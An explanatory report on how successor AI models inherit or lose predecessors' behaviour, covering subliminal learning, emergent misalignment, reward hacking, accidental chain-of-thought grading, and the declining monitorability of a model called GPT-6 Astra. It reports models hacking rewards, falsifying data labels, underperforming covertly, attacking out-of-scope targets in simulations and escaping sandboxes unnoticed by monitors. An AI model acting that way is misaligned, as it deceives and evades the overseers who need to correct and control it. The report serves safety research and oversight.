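A successor can start from its predecessor's weights, learn from its outputs, learn from the same data, or go through the same safety training.

A model that continues training from the same weights keeps its old behaviour until the new training changes it. Developers can also reuse weights in a new architecture. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) describes turning a dense model's feed-forward layers into experts, replacing full attention with linear attention, or letting attention look both ways so that a left-to-right model becomes a diffusion model. The converted model then needs more training, which can damage its behaviour. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) warns that its own conversion may weaken instruction following and alignment because it trains mostly on pretraining-style text, and says that all existing distillation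 methods for building hybrids share this problem.

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The student doesn't need the teacher's weights, so it can have a different design. *Attention to Mamba* (2026), for example, distils a transformer into a state-space model.

Shared data can affect any architecture that learns from it. The clearest evidence comes from models with 6.9 billion weights, described by Barez and colleagues, whose developers filtered text related to biological hazards out of pretraining. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, which was hard to add later by fine-tuning. This evidence concerns knowledge, and a tendency such as honesty may depend less on particular documents.

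When a developer repeats the safety training on a new model, that model doesn't inherit the trained behaviour from the old one. *Stuck on "A"* (2026) replaced 21 of the 28 attention layers in a small Qwen model and then trained a persona into it, without large losses on other tests. Because the persona training came after the conversion, the result shows only that the training still works on the new design, though the paper presents it as evidence that persona training can survive a change of architecture.

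Repeating safety training can also fail if the new model takes in information differently. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) taught models to work with text in a transformed format. The models still refused harmful requests in plain text, but failed to refuse 40.3% of those in the transformed format. More refusal training in plain text only lowered this figure to 38.3%, while refusal training in the transformed format largely restored refusals. A developer who reuses an old safety dataset unchanged could therefore get good results on the old tests and miss the failure.

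### Subliminal learning

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the teacher's outputs. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the remaining numbers, and it developed the same preference. Code and written reasoning carried traits too. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports that a student can pick up misalignment from data that contains no misaligned outputs.

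Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights. They also proved a theorem that helps to explain why a shared start matters. Suppose teacher and student both begin at weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's training moves its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Its outputs on the unrelated data then change by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce its squared distance from those outputs, its weights change by

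$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The student's step therefore can't point away from the teacher's. If the teacher gained its trait by a small gradient step on some loss, the student's step lowers that loss too, or at worst leaves it unchanged to a first approximation.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its preference for owls is $a$, and the number it writes is $a + b$. The teacher's training raises $a$ by 1, so its number also rises by 1. A student that learns to write the higher number raises both weights by 0.5, so its preference for owls rises too. In a real network, the effect of each weight depends on the others, so a model that starts from different weights might write $b - a$. To raise its number by 1, that model would lower $a$ by 0.5,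 and its preference for owls would fall.

The theorem covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that each later step starts from different weights, where the two directions may no longer agree. Kitkana and Arora checked this with a small classifier of handwritten digits with ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned the digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student still classified 55% of digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

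The student's updates pointed towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine similarity below 0.01. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. So an effect that is tiny at each step can still build up over a training run.

Blank and colleagues found a similar process in language models. The teacher's instruction acted much like a steering vector, and the student learned a vector pointing in nearly the same direction. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented almost all of the transfer. Two models with different internal representations would respond differently to the same numbers, just as a probe trained on one may fail on the other. When the researchers steered an OLMo model with its own vector for a trait,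 it became worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with that trait.

### Transfer to a model with new weights

A shared start helps but is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number sequences from teachers that differed from them in various ways, then measured how far the students' probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal rose above that of a matched control.

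| Student compared with teacher (Pythia models unless stated) | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

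The effect between different models was typically very small, but one student that differed in both starting weights and data order gained 61 points. The strongest transfer often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, damage that a developer would probably notice. Among OLMo models, sharing the starting weights made no clear difference when the pretraining text differed.

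Filtering the numbers may not help much. When Tang and colleagues replaced a Pythia teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer within a single model remained. In earlier work on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers nearly eliminated transfer, so the signal apparently takes different forms in different models.

Traits transferred between models more reliably when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its finished text. In this method, the student writes the text and the teacher gives its probability for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In one test across model sizes, almost none of the effect remained when Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss. So the trait probably passed through the probabilities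 of words like "bear", though neither model had to write them.

A lineage restarted from new random weights therefore loses most of the hidden channel but keeps the ordinary one. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on outputs from previous ones. This could pass on flaws whatever the starting weights. Hidden transfer between models is also weak and unpredictable, so developers can't rely on it to preserve good behaviour.

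Nearly all this evidence concerns favourite animals, colours and trees in models far smaller than commercial ones. But the effects can spread beyond text. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student trained on number sequences as the text-reading part of an image generator, which then drew the student's favourite animal more often. They also developed a method that identified the hidden trait of nearly every student from its weights alone.

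### Narrow training with broad effects

A new objective can also produce behaviour the predecessor never had. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance or sports. On 168 prompts about other subjects, each asked eight times, they gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

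Researchers use these models because they show the effect, so the rates don't indicate how often it would happen in ordinary training. A replication by Schreiber and Goldstein, described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), found misalignment consistent across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly at the largest sizes. A developer who tests a new objective on a small model first could therefore miss the problem.

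*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rates also change substantially when a different judge or threshold is used to score the same answers, and that the usual test can't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. It proposes measuring eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and comparing each model with one fine-tuned on harmless data. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such wide effects. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a bad persona the model already has from pretraining.

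Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward without doing the intended task, can generalise too. Golechha and colleagues trained OLMo and GPT-OSS models to hack rewards and reported misalignment beyond the trained behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) then tested whether a monitor reading these models' reasoning could tell when a hint had influenced their code. For OLMo, the detection rate fell from 75% to 25% over 1,200 training steps, while for GPT-OSS it stayed between 88% and 94%. The samples were small, but the results suggest that similar changes of objective can have quite different side effects in two models.

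Successors usually get more reinforcement learning than their predecessors, so they have more opportunity to find such flaws. *CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that as researchers scaled up this training, agents discovered more complex hacks that were harder to detect.

### How long safety training lasts

There is less direct evidence that safety training survives later training. In the experiments with transformed text, plain-text refusals held up throughout the adaptation. Gong and colleagues cite other studies in which models refused less reliably after fine-tuning, even on harmless data. But unwanted "backdoor" behaviours, which stay hidden until a particular trigger sets them off, have survived safety training meant to remove them.

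Gong and colleagues list several methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning, including Safe LoRA, SafeGrad and SafeMERGE. They say it is still unclear whether protection established at one checkpoint lasts through a long series of different updates. Successive model versions go through such a series.

Researchers can use persona vectors, which are steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy, to intervene during training. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers can measure how far fine-tuning moves a model along such a vector, and can check new training data against the vector before using it. Steering the model towards the trait during fine-tuning limits how much of the trait it acquires, presumably because the weights then need to change less in that direction.

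Some fixes for emergent misalignment make it harder to find. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes three that reduced the rate of misbehaviour, but what remained appeared only when the prompt contained certain triggers, some of them harmless. A model like this could pass the standard tests used on its predecessor and still misbehave in use. None of these methods can be used to certify in advance how far an update can change behaviour; such certification is a separate area of research.

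### Chains of thought graded by accident

Developers don't always know what objective they have used. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded models' chains of thought during some of its reinforcement learning. The language models that scored responses could see the reasoning as well as the result. OpenAI discovered this when it built a system to detect such errors and ran it on past training runs. The affected graders had scored 1.5% of attempts in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

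A model rewarded for reasoning that looks acceptable may learn to leave out information that a monitor needs. OpenAI warned in 2025 that optimising the chain of thought against specific criteria "can cause a model to hide its intent" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *The Most Forbidden Technique*).

OpenAI concluded that the accident probably did little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated GPT-5.4 Instant's training without the error and found no difference in the monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

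Redwood Research mostly agreed, saying the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have caused. But it described damage that these checks could miss. Suppose the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the graders penalised it only in those attempts. That would be 15 attempts in every million overall (Redwood's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning, and its monitorability score, stayed the same. A successor trained on its outputs could then learn the same omission.

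Redwood put the chance that training had suppressed something of this sort at about 3%. OpenAI's experiments on deliberate grading used more affected samples than all but one of the released models, and found no substantial changes. But the experiments measured properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, which may respond to training at a different rate from rare admissions of bad intent.

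Anthropic had made similar mistakes, exposing the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* praised OpenAI, by contrast, for "seemingly succeeding" in avoiding the problem. Evidently neither outsiders nor, for a while, OpenAI itself could tell what OpenAI's objective had been.

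### Forecasting behaviour from training dynamics

A developer who can't predict the effects of a new objective may still get some warning during training. Barez and colleagues mention a model that predicts reward hacking with a ROC-AUC of 0.82, meaning that it ranks a random case of hacking above a random case without it 82% of the time. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026), the original study, examined language models about the size of GPT-2. It compared responses to the same prompt at successive checkpoints and counted a change as reward hacking if the learned reward rose while an outside judge's score fell. This happened in 127 of 1,920 comparisons.

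The predictor used only measurements from before each change, such as both scores, the response's length and the reward model's uncertainty. It caught 79% of the hacking cases, but only 17% of its warnings were correct. On a test set of 576 comparisons, this means it gave about 180 warnings, 30 of them correct, and missed eight cases. Abahana therefore recommends using it to decide which outputs people should review.

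The predictor may do worse on a new model because Abahana split the comparisons at random, so the same prompts and training runs appeared in both the training and test data. The strongest warning sign was a high judge score, and a low learned reward was another. A high score has more room to fall and a low reward has more room to rise, so part of the predictor's success may be regression to the mean.

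EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tried to detect exploits while they were still very rare. The researchers trained a copy of the model to produce exploits, then used the openings of the copy's reasoning to start the original model's answers. To estimate how often the original would produce exploits without these openings, they weighted each exploit by how likely the original was to write the opening itself, relative to the copy. If the original was a thousand times less likely to write it, the exploit counted as a thousandth of one.

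At the first checkpoint, this method estimated an exploit rate of 3 in a billion, when the true rate was about 3 in 10,000. The trend over the first few checkpoints was much more informative. It perfectly separated the six cases in which exploits later exceeded 10% of answers from the ten in which they didn't. EleutherAI thinks this test was too easy, because most of the ten came from models that had never trained on exploits. The test also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

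The estimates were low because most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning that happened to produce cheating code, with no sign of an intention to cheat. Exploits that looked deliberate became common only later, so a monitor that searches for suspicious reasoning would miss many of the early ones.

Other signals come from the training run. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compared the main direction of the weight updates at checkpoints 20 and 80. The similarity was about 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in a run with reward hacking. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026), a model answering medical questions reached the maximum reward at about step 50. Its answers got shorter at step 60, it searched less at step 110, and its language drifted at step 140. A weaker checker gave lower rewards but caused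 none of these problems.

Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all such warning signs are retrospective. Researchers usually know how a run ended before they search its checkpoints for a signal. To use a warning sign on a successor model, a developer would have to set the alarm threshold from older runs, and a new objective or architecture could change which readings are normal.

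## What happened to monitoring between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra?

A developer who can't predict how a new model will behave can still watch it work. Usually a second AI model, called a monitor, reads the first model's actions, and often its chain of thought, and flags anything suspicious for a person to check. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

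In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, during testing. Outside investigators relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported that the new model's reasoning was less informative to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Why transformers write out their reasoning

In an ordinary transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward from earlier tokens to later ones. It can get from a late layer back to an early one only if the model writes a token, which then becomes part of its input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the written text at some point.

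Suppose a model has 60 layers. If it has to answer immediately, it can do at most 60 layers of sequential computation, however long the question is. If it first writes 500 tokens of reasoning, the maximum rises to 501 × 60, or about 30,000 layers. The model therefore can't solve a problem that needs thousands of sequential steps unless it writes something down first.

The monitor also has to understand what the model writes. Korbak and colleagues expect this by default, because models learn in pretraining to use words roughly as people do. They add that models often reason out loud even when they don't need to, although this is less dependable than when they do need to. None of this guarantees that the monitor will see the incriminating part of a model's reasoning. If that part is short enough, the model could keep it inside a single pass through the layers and write out only the innocent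 part.

### What recurrent depth changes

Recurrent depth is another name for the looping described earlier. In a looped model, the number of layer steps per token is

$$\text{depth} = L_{\text{once}} + r\,L_{\text{loop}}$$

where $L_{\text{once}}$ counts the layers used once, $L_{\text{loop}}$ those in the loop, and $r$ the number of passes. With 20 layers outside the loop and 40 inside, one pass gives a depth of 60, two passes 100, four passes 180 and 32 passes 1,300. The model still writes one token at a time and can still produce a chain of thought, as Raschka emphasises. It simply needs to write less to complete the same number of steps.

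Looped models tend to do better at reasoning than at factual recall, and a 2025 study that Raschka describes also found this. Adding loops should therefore lead to more unwritten reasoning, though the size of the effect depends on the number of passes.

An ordinary model with more layers would have the same advantage. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent* argues that monitoring 32 layers used twice is not inherently harder than monitoring 64 layers used once. The worry is that a developer can increase the number of passes after training more easily than they could add layers to an ordinary transformer. The research model Huginn, for example, averaged 32 passes in training and can run with 64.

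Loops might even give monitors extra information. One commenter on the same post experimented with Ouro, a small looped model trained to produce a valid next token after every pass. More than 95% of tokens were the same after every pass, so a monitor could concentrate on the few that the extra passes changed. But the monitor couldn't tell from a change why it happened, and many of the changes affected only the phrasing.

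### The warning and the press report

Korbak and colleagues listed several ways chains of thought could become less useful to monitors. Heavier reinforcement learning might make the text less readable. Developers might reward reasoning for looking good, directly or by accident. New architectures might let models reason at length in their internal activity, and such models "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts". The paper's many signatories included Jakub Pachocki and others from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They suggested that developers who deploy an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought should explain the decision in the model's system card, the safety document published with a release.

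On 1 September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research responded that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). The report was milder, saying that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the reasoning legible and that the loss of visibility was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra.

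Pachocki replied within hours that the reporting was confused. He gave one technical fact, that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and when Hashim asked for details, OpenAI pointed to Pachocki's statement. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper, who had since joined OpenAI, came closer to a denial. He wrote that the day a leading lab trains a frontier-scale recurrent model would be one of the darkest in AI, and that "this day is not today" (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). He may have meant only models with much more recurrence than the report described.

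OpenAI has confirmed a limit on Astra's depth but not its design. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses loops, but points out that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent* guesses three or four passes. If Astra's stack of layers is half as deep as GPT-4's and the whole stack loops, four passes would make it twice as deep as GPT-4, the most that the statement allows.

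### What a monitor could see

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on 3 September. To measure monitorability, its researchers had Astra perform tasks and asked a second model, the monitor, questions about what Astra had done. In some tests, they put a hint in the task and asked the monitor whether it had influenced Astra's answer. In others, they asked whether Astra had tried to cheat. The monitor saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and final answers, or all of these.

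The score depends on the share of real cases that the monitor catches and the share of innocent cases that it clears. Judging by its name, g-mean², it is the product of the two. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% would then score 0.72, and one that flags everything would score zero.

Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor saw only the chain of thought. It also scored lower at most lengths when the monitor saw everything, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in use. When the monitor saw only actions and answers, Astra scored higher.

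Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. At medium effort, Astra writes far less reasoning than Sol and more often writes little or none. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of equal length, much of the difference disappeared for longer ones, but it persisted in a few tests, including one on destructive actions. In a test on health questions, outside information shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave what looked like an independent justification in its reasoning.

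The better score from actions is only partly encouraging. OpenAI attributed some of the improvement to a test in which Astra was worse than Sol at concealing a violation, and some to the monitor's mistakes about Sol. In two tests, however, Astra's final answers did disclose more than Sol's about what had influenced them.

OpenAI then instructed the models to misbehave without being noticed. In one experiment, it told both to deliberately give wrong answers to some questions about hazardous knowledge. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert underperformance reliably. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said it felt as if Astra sometimes underperformed in this way, though he gave no measurements.

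Monitors were much better at detecting sabotage, because they could check what the model had done. A specialised monitor with the full record caught almost all of it, although OpenAI's production system sometimes failed to give these cases top priority.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. It infers that the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour the model can carry out without written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this inference. A task may require written reasoning without requiring any that is incriminating, so a model may be able to carry out more tasks unnoticed than it can do without writing.

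AISI tested Astra before release and found that its reasoning was generally understandable but more compressed than Sol's, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. Outsiders normally see only summaries of the reasoning, and on long simulated cyber tasks up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

### A forecast about control that failed

Monitors are more trustworthy if a model can't easily choose what its reasoning reveals. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes a test of this ability, called controllability, that OpenAI published in March 2026. It pairs more than 13,000 ordinary test questions with instructions about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The score is the share of chains of thought that comply. None of the 13 models tested scored above 15.4%.

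The researchers also found that larger models had somewhat more control. Control fell when models reasoned for longer and when they received more training after pretraining. In a version of OLMo 3 with 7 billion weights, it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Anyone who extended these trends to a larger model with more reinforcement learning would have expected the added size to increase control and the added training to reduce it. The effect of training looked much stronger.

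Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied with instructions about its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI found that this control had increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with its previous models. In AISI's own version of the test, the rates were 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. Even Astra had much less control over longer reasoning.

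Even if correct, the OLMo result may have had little bearing on Astra. The small model's reinforcement learning was in mathematics. Pachocki (2026) points out in *An Alien Mind* that modern reasoning models also learn to use tools and to communicate with people and other AI systems, and that developers have to supervise many of those interactions. The term "reinforcement learning" may therefore cover two rather different kinds of training. OpenAI had cautioned in March that it didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low.

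There is also some evidence that a model's control over its chain of thought makes it harder to monitor, even if the model was not trained to evade monitors. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) trained models to write their mathematical reasoning in the voice of a persona, and monitors could then infer less from that reasoning.

### Reasoning without writing

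AISI also measured how hard a competition mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any reasoning, expressed as a 50% time horizon. Sol's was 3.6 minutes and Astra's 30.9 minutes, an 8.6-fold increase. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

Other tests support the same conclusion. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 benchmarks covering more than mathematics. It estimates that the horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left few failures from which to estimate a limit.

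The same researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If 30 minutes is about right for Astra, models reached that level at least three years early. Even the low end of the researchers' range for Astra is above the 7 minutes they had forecast for 2028.

*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* tested how many facts a model can chain together without writing anything down. To name the capital of the country where a certain author was born, for instance, a model has to recall the birthplace, then the country, then its capital. Astra could manage roughly four or five such steps, some involving fairly obscure facts, compared with two or three for Sol.

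### Better behaviour on most tests, but not all

If someone had assumed that a less monitorable model would also behave worse, most of the results would have surprised them.

| Measure | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | 73 | 34 |
| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned cyber task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
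| Harmful or unauthorised outcomes in simulated office work | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified data labels | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Mentioned possibly being in a test, in the coding tasks | OpenAI | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulation | AISI | less often | more often |

The coding figures come from a replay of OpenAI employees' past tasks. Researchers had both models write a new final turn for each conversation, with another model simulating the results of any tools they used. The difference between 73 and 34 flags is too large to be explained by chance. But flags for searching for credentials became more common.

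But OpenAI identified the misbehaviour by judging the models' chains of thought, and Astra's had become less informative. If both models had misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have had to catch less than half as much of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's to produce these numbers (34 is 47% of 73). Worse detection seems unlikely to account for the whole difference, because OpenAI's examples of severe misbehaviour are mostly actions, such as deleting data without approval, which leave a record even if the model writes nothing. Still, the true improvement could be smaller than 53%.

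Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave both models a simulated research task on AI welfare. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. Sol had few runs, but even the low end of its 95% interval, about 27%, is far above Astra's rate. Apollo nevertheless said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and at the highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 50.6% of samples.

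AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (28 September 2026), however, reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than Sol or GPT-5.5. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that other people's systems depend on. AISI gave Astra difficult simulated security exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake. Another AI model simulated everything outside the exercise, so no real systems were at risk. In the version that OpenAI reported in September, Astra made out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled out using it.

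This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's planted-target test. Both tests gave models very difficult security problems and a tempting route outside the assigned task. Astra never took that route in OpenAI's test, but in AISI's it did so more often than its predecessor. A forecaster who had seen only OpenAI's result would have predicted AISI's wrongly. In its reasoning, Astra often mentioned that AISI's environment might be simulated, and AISI could not yet say how much this affected Astra's actions.

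### What caused the change?

OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that it did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's chains of thought by grading them, and "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain the difference in controllability. It has also found that, across a few generations of models, controllability correlates with the ability to act without written reasoning. Pachocki gives three reasons for the wider decline in monitoring: the mixing of reasoning with supervised communication, models' growing ability to reason about and manipulate their own reasoning, and pretraining that makes models much smarter without any written reasoning.

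Several facts favour this view. Astra's architecture presumably stayed the same throughout its reinforcement learning, so a new architecture can't have directly caused the rise in control during that stage. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Anthropic's Claude models already had much more control than OpenAI's before Astra, so high control doesn't depend on whatever OpenAI changed. Anthropic's accidental grading of chains of thought may partly explain Claude's higher control. Better models also tend to need fewer words. Raschka notes that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna used about 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and few people took Sol's lower token use as evidence of hidden reasoning.

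Critics reply that the jump is too big to come from ordinary progress. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that, based on Astra's general ability, its mathematics horizon without written reasoning should be 5 to 9 minutes. The measured horizon was 30.9 minutes, three to six times as long. The paper suggests recurrent depth, unnoticed pressure on the reasoning, or a change in pretraining data as possible explanations. That data may now contain many descriptions of how AI companies monitor their models.

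The strongest evidence that loops have an effect comes from unwritten reasoning. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* had models follow a series of small arithmetic updates without writing down intermediate results. Astra could follow about four times as many updates as Sol and seven times as many as GPT-4, although its depth is supposedly at most twice GPT-4's. The post proposes that this could happen if all the passes through a loop shared one cache, where a transformer stores information about earlier tokens. The first pass on a new token could then read what the last pass had stored for the previous token. This would let information travel from late passes back to early ones without the model writing it down, so a limit on depth per token would no longer limit the depth of the whole calculation.

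Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra's cache works this way. Nanbeige, the developer of a small looped model that Raschka describes, tried sharing the cache between passes and found that it hurt performance. The arithmetic result could also have a more mundane explanation, such as better training.

OpenAI's claim about architecture is about a model's control over its written reasoning, while the critics' best evidence is about reasoning without writing, so both could be right. But OpenAI also reports that the two abilities are correlated. If loops improve unwritten reasoning, and being able to reason without writing lets a model write whatever it is asked to, then the architecture could have increased control indirectly. A comparison across a few generations can't rule this out, because OpenAI also changed its training data, scale and reinforcement learning. In the system card, OpenAI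 expresses confidence in its claim but gives no experiment to support it.

The right experiment would train a looped model and an ordinary one on the same data, with the same reinforcement learning, and test both before and after that stage. Writing $c$ for the controllability score, the quantity of interest is

$$(c_{\text{looped, after}} - c_{\text{looped, before}}) - (c_{\text{ordinary, after}} - c_{\text{ordinary, before}})$$

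Suppose control rises from 10% to 60% in the looped model. If it rises from 10% to 55% in the ordinary model, the loops account for only 5 points of the increase, but if it rises only to 15%, they account for 45. The researchers should also compare the two models' scores before reinforcement learning, in case loops raise control from the start, and measure the time horizon without written reasoning. A third model, with a separate layer for each layer step in the looped one, would show whether any effect came from the loops or just from greater depth.

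Researchers can build such pairs. Raschka describes SMELT, a September 2026 study that compared looped and ordinary mixture-of-experts models with up to 54 billion weights, using matched amounts of compute. The study measured prediction loss but not monitorability. A small version of the experiment might mislead, since the earlier result from the 7-billion-weight OLMo was in the opposite direction from Astra's. Only OpenAI could run the comparison with Astra's own training methods.

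Until someone does, the most defensible position is that loops, if Astra has them, probably contributed to its unwritten reasoning, and that we don't know how much, if at all, they contributed to its control over written reasoning. OpenAI would arguably be better off if the critics were right, because it could remove a harmful architectural change from the next model, whereas a decline caused by general capability would continue as models improve.

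Some objections don't depend on the cause. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and use many more passes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI has said it will not accept further degradation beyond a limit it has not yet specified, unless it finds new ways to show that alignment generalises.

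### GPT-6.2 and AISI's December report

Later tests showed that the monitored agents had become much more capable. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

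AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was responding to security alerts on the network. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against concluding that the models could evade a capable security team.

The next day, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that GPT-6 Astra's horizon without written reasoning was about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for any model tested earlier. That ratio is smaller than the one reported in September, when the comparison was with Sol alone. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they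 struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

The report also covered other developers' models. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. OpenAI's choice of architecture can't explain this result, although Anthropic may have made changes of its own.

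This result also limits what one can conclude from Astra's better score on action monitoring, because OpenAI didn't ask the model to avoid detection and AISI did. AISI still considers monitoring useful. In its sandbox tests, monitors caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. But AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

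## Which parts of a safety case fail when the model changes?

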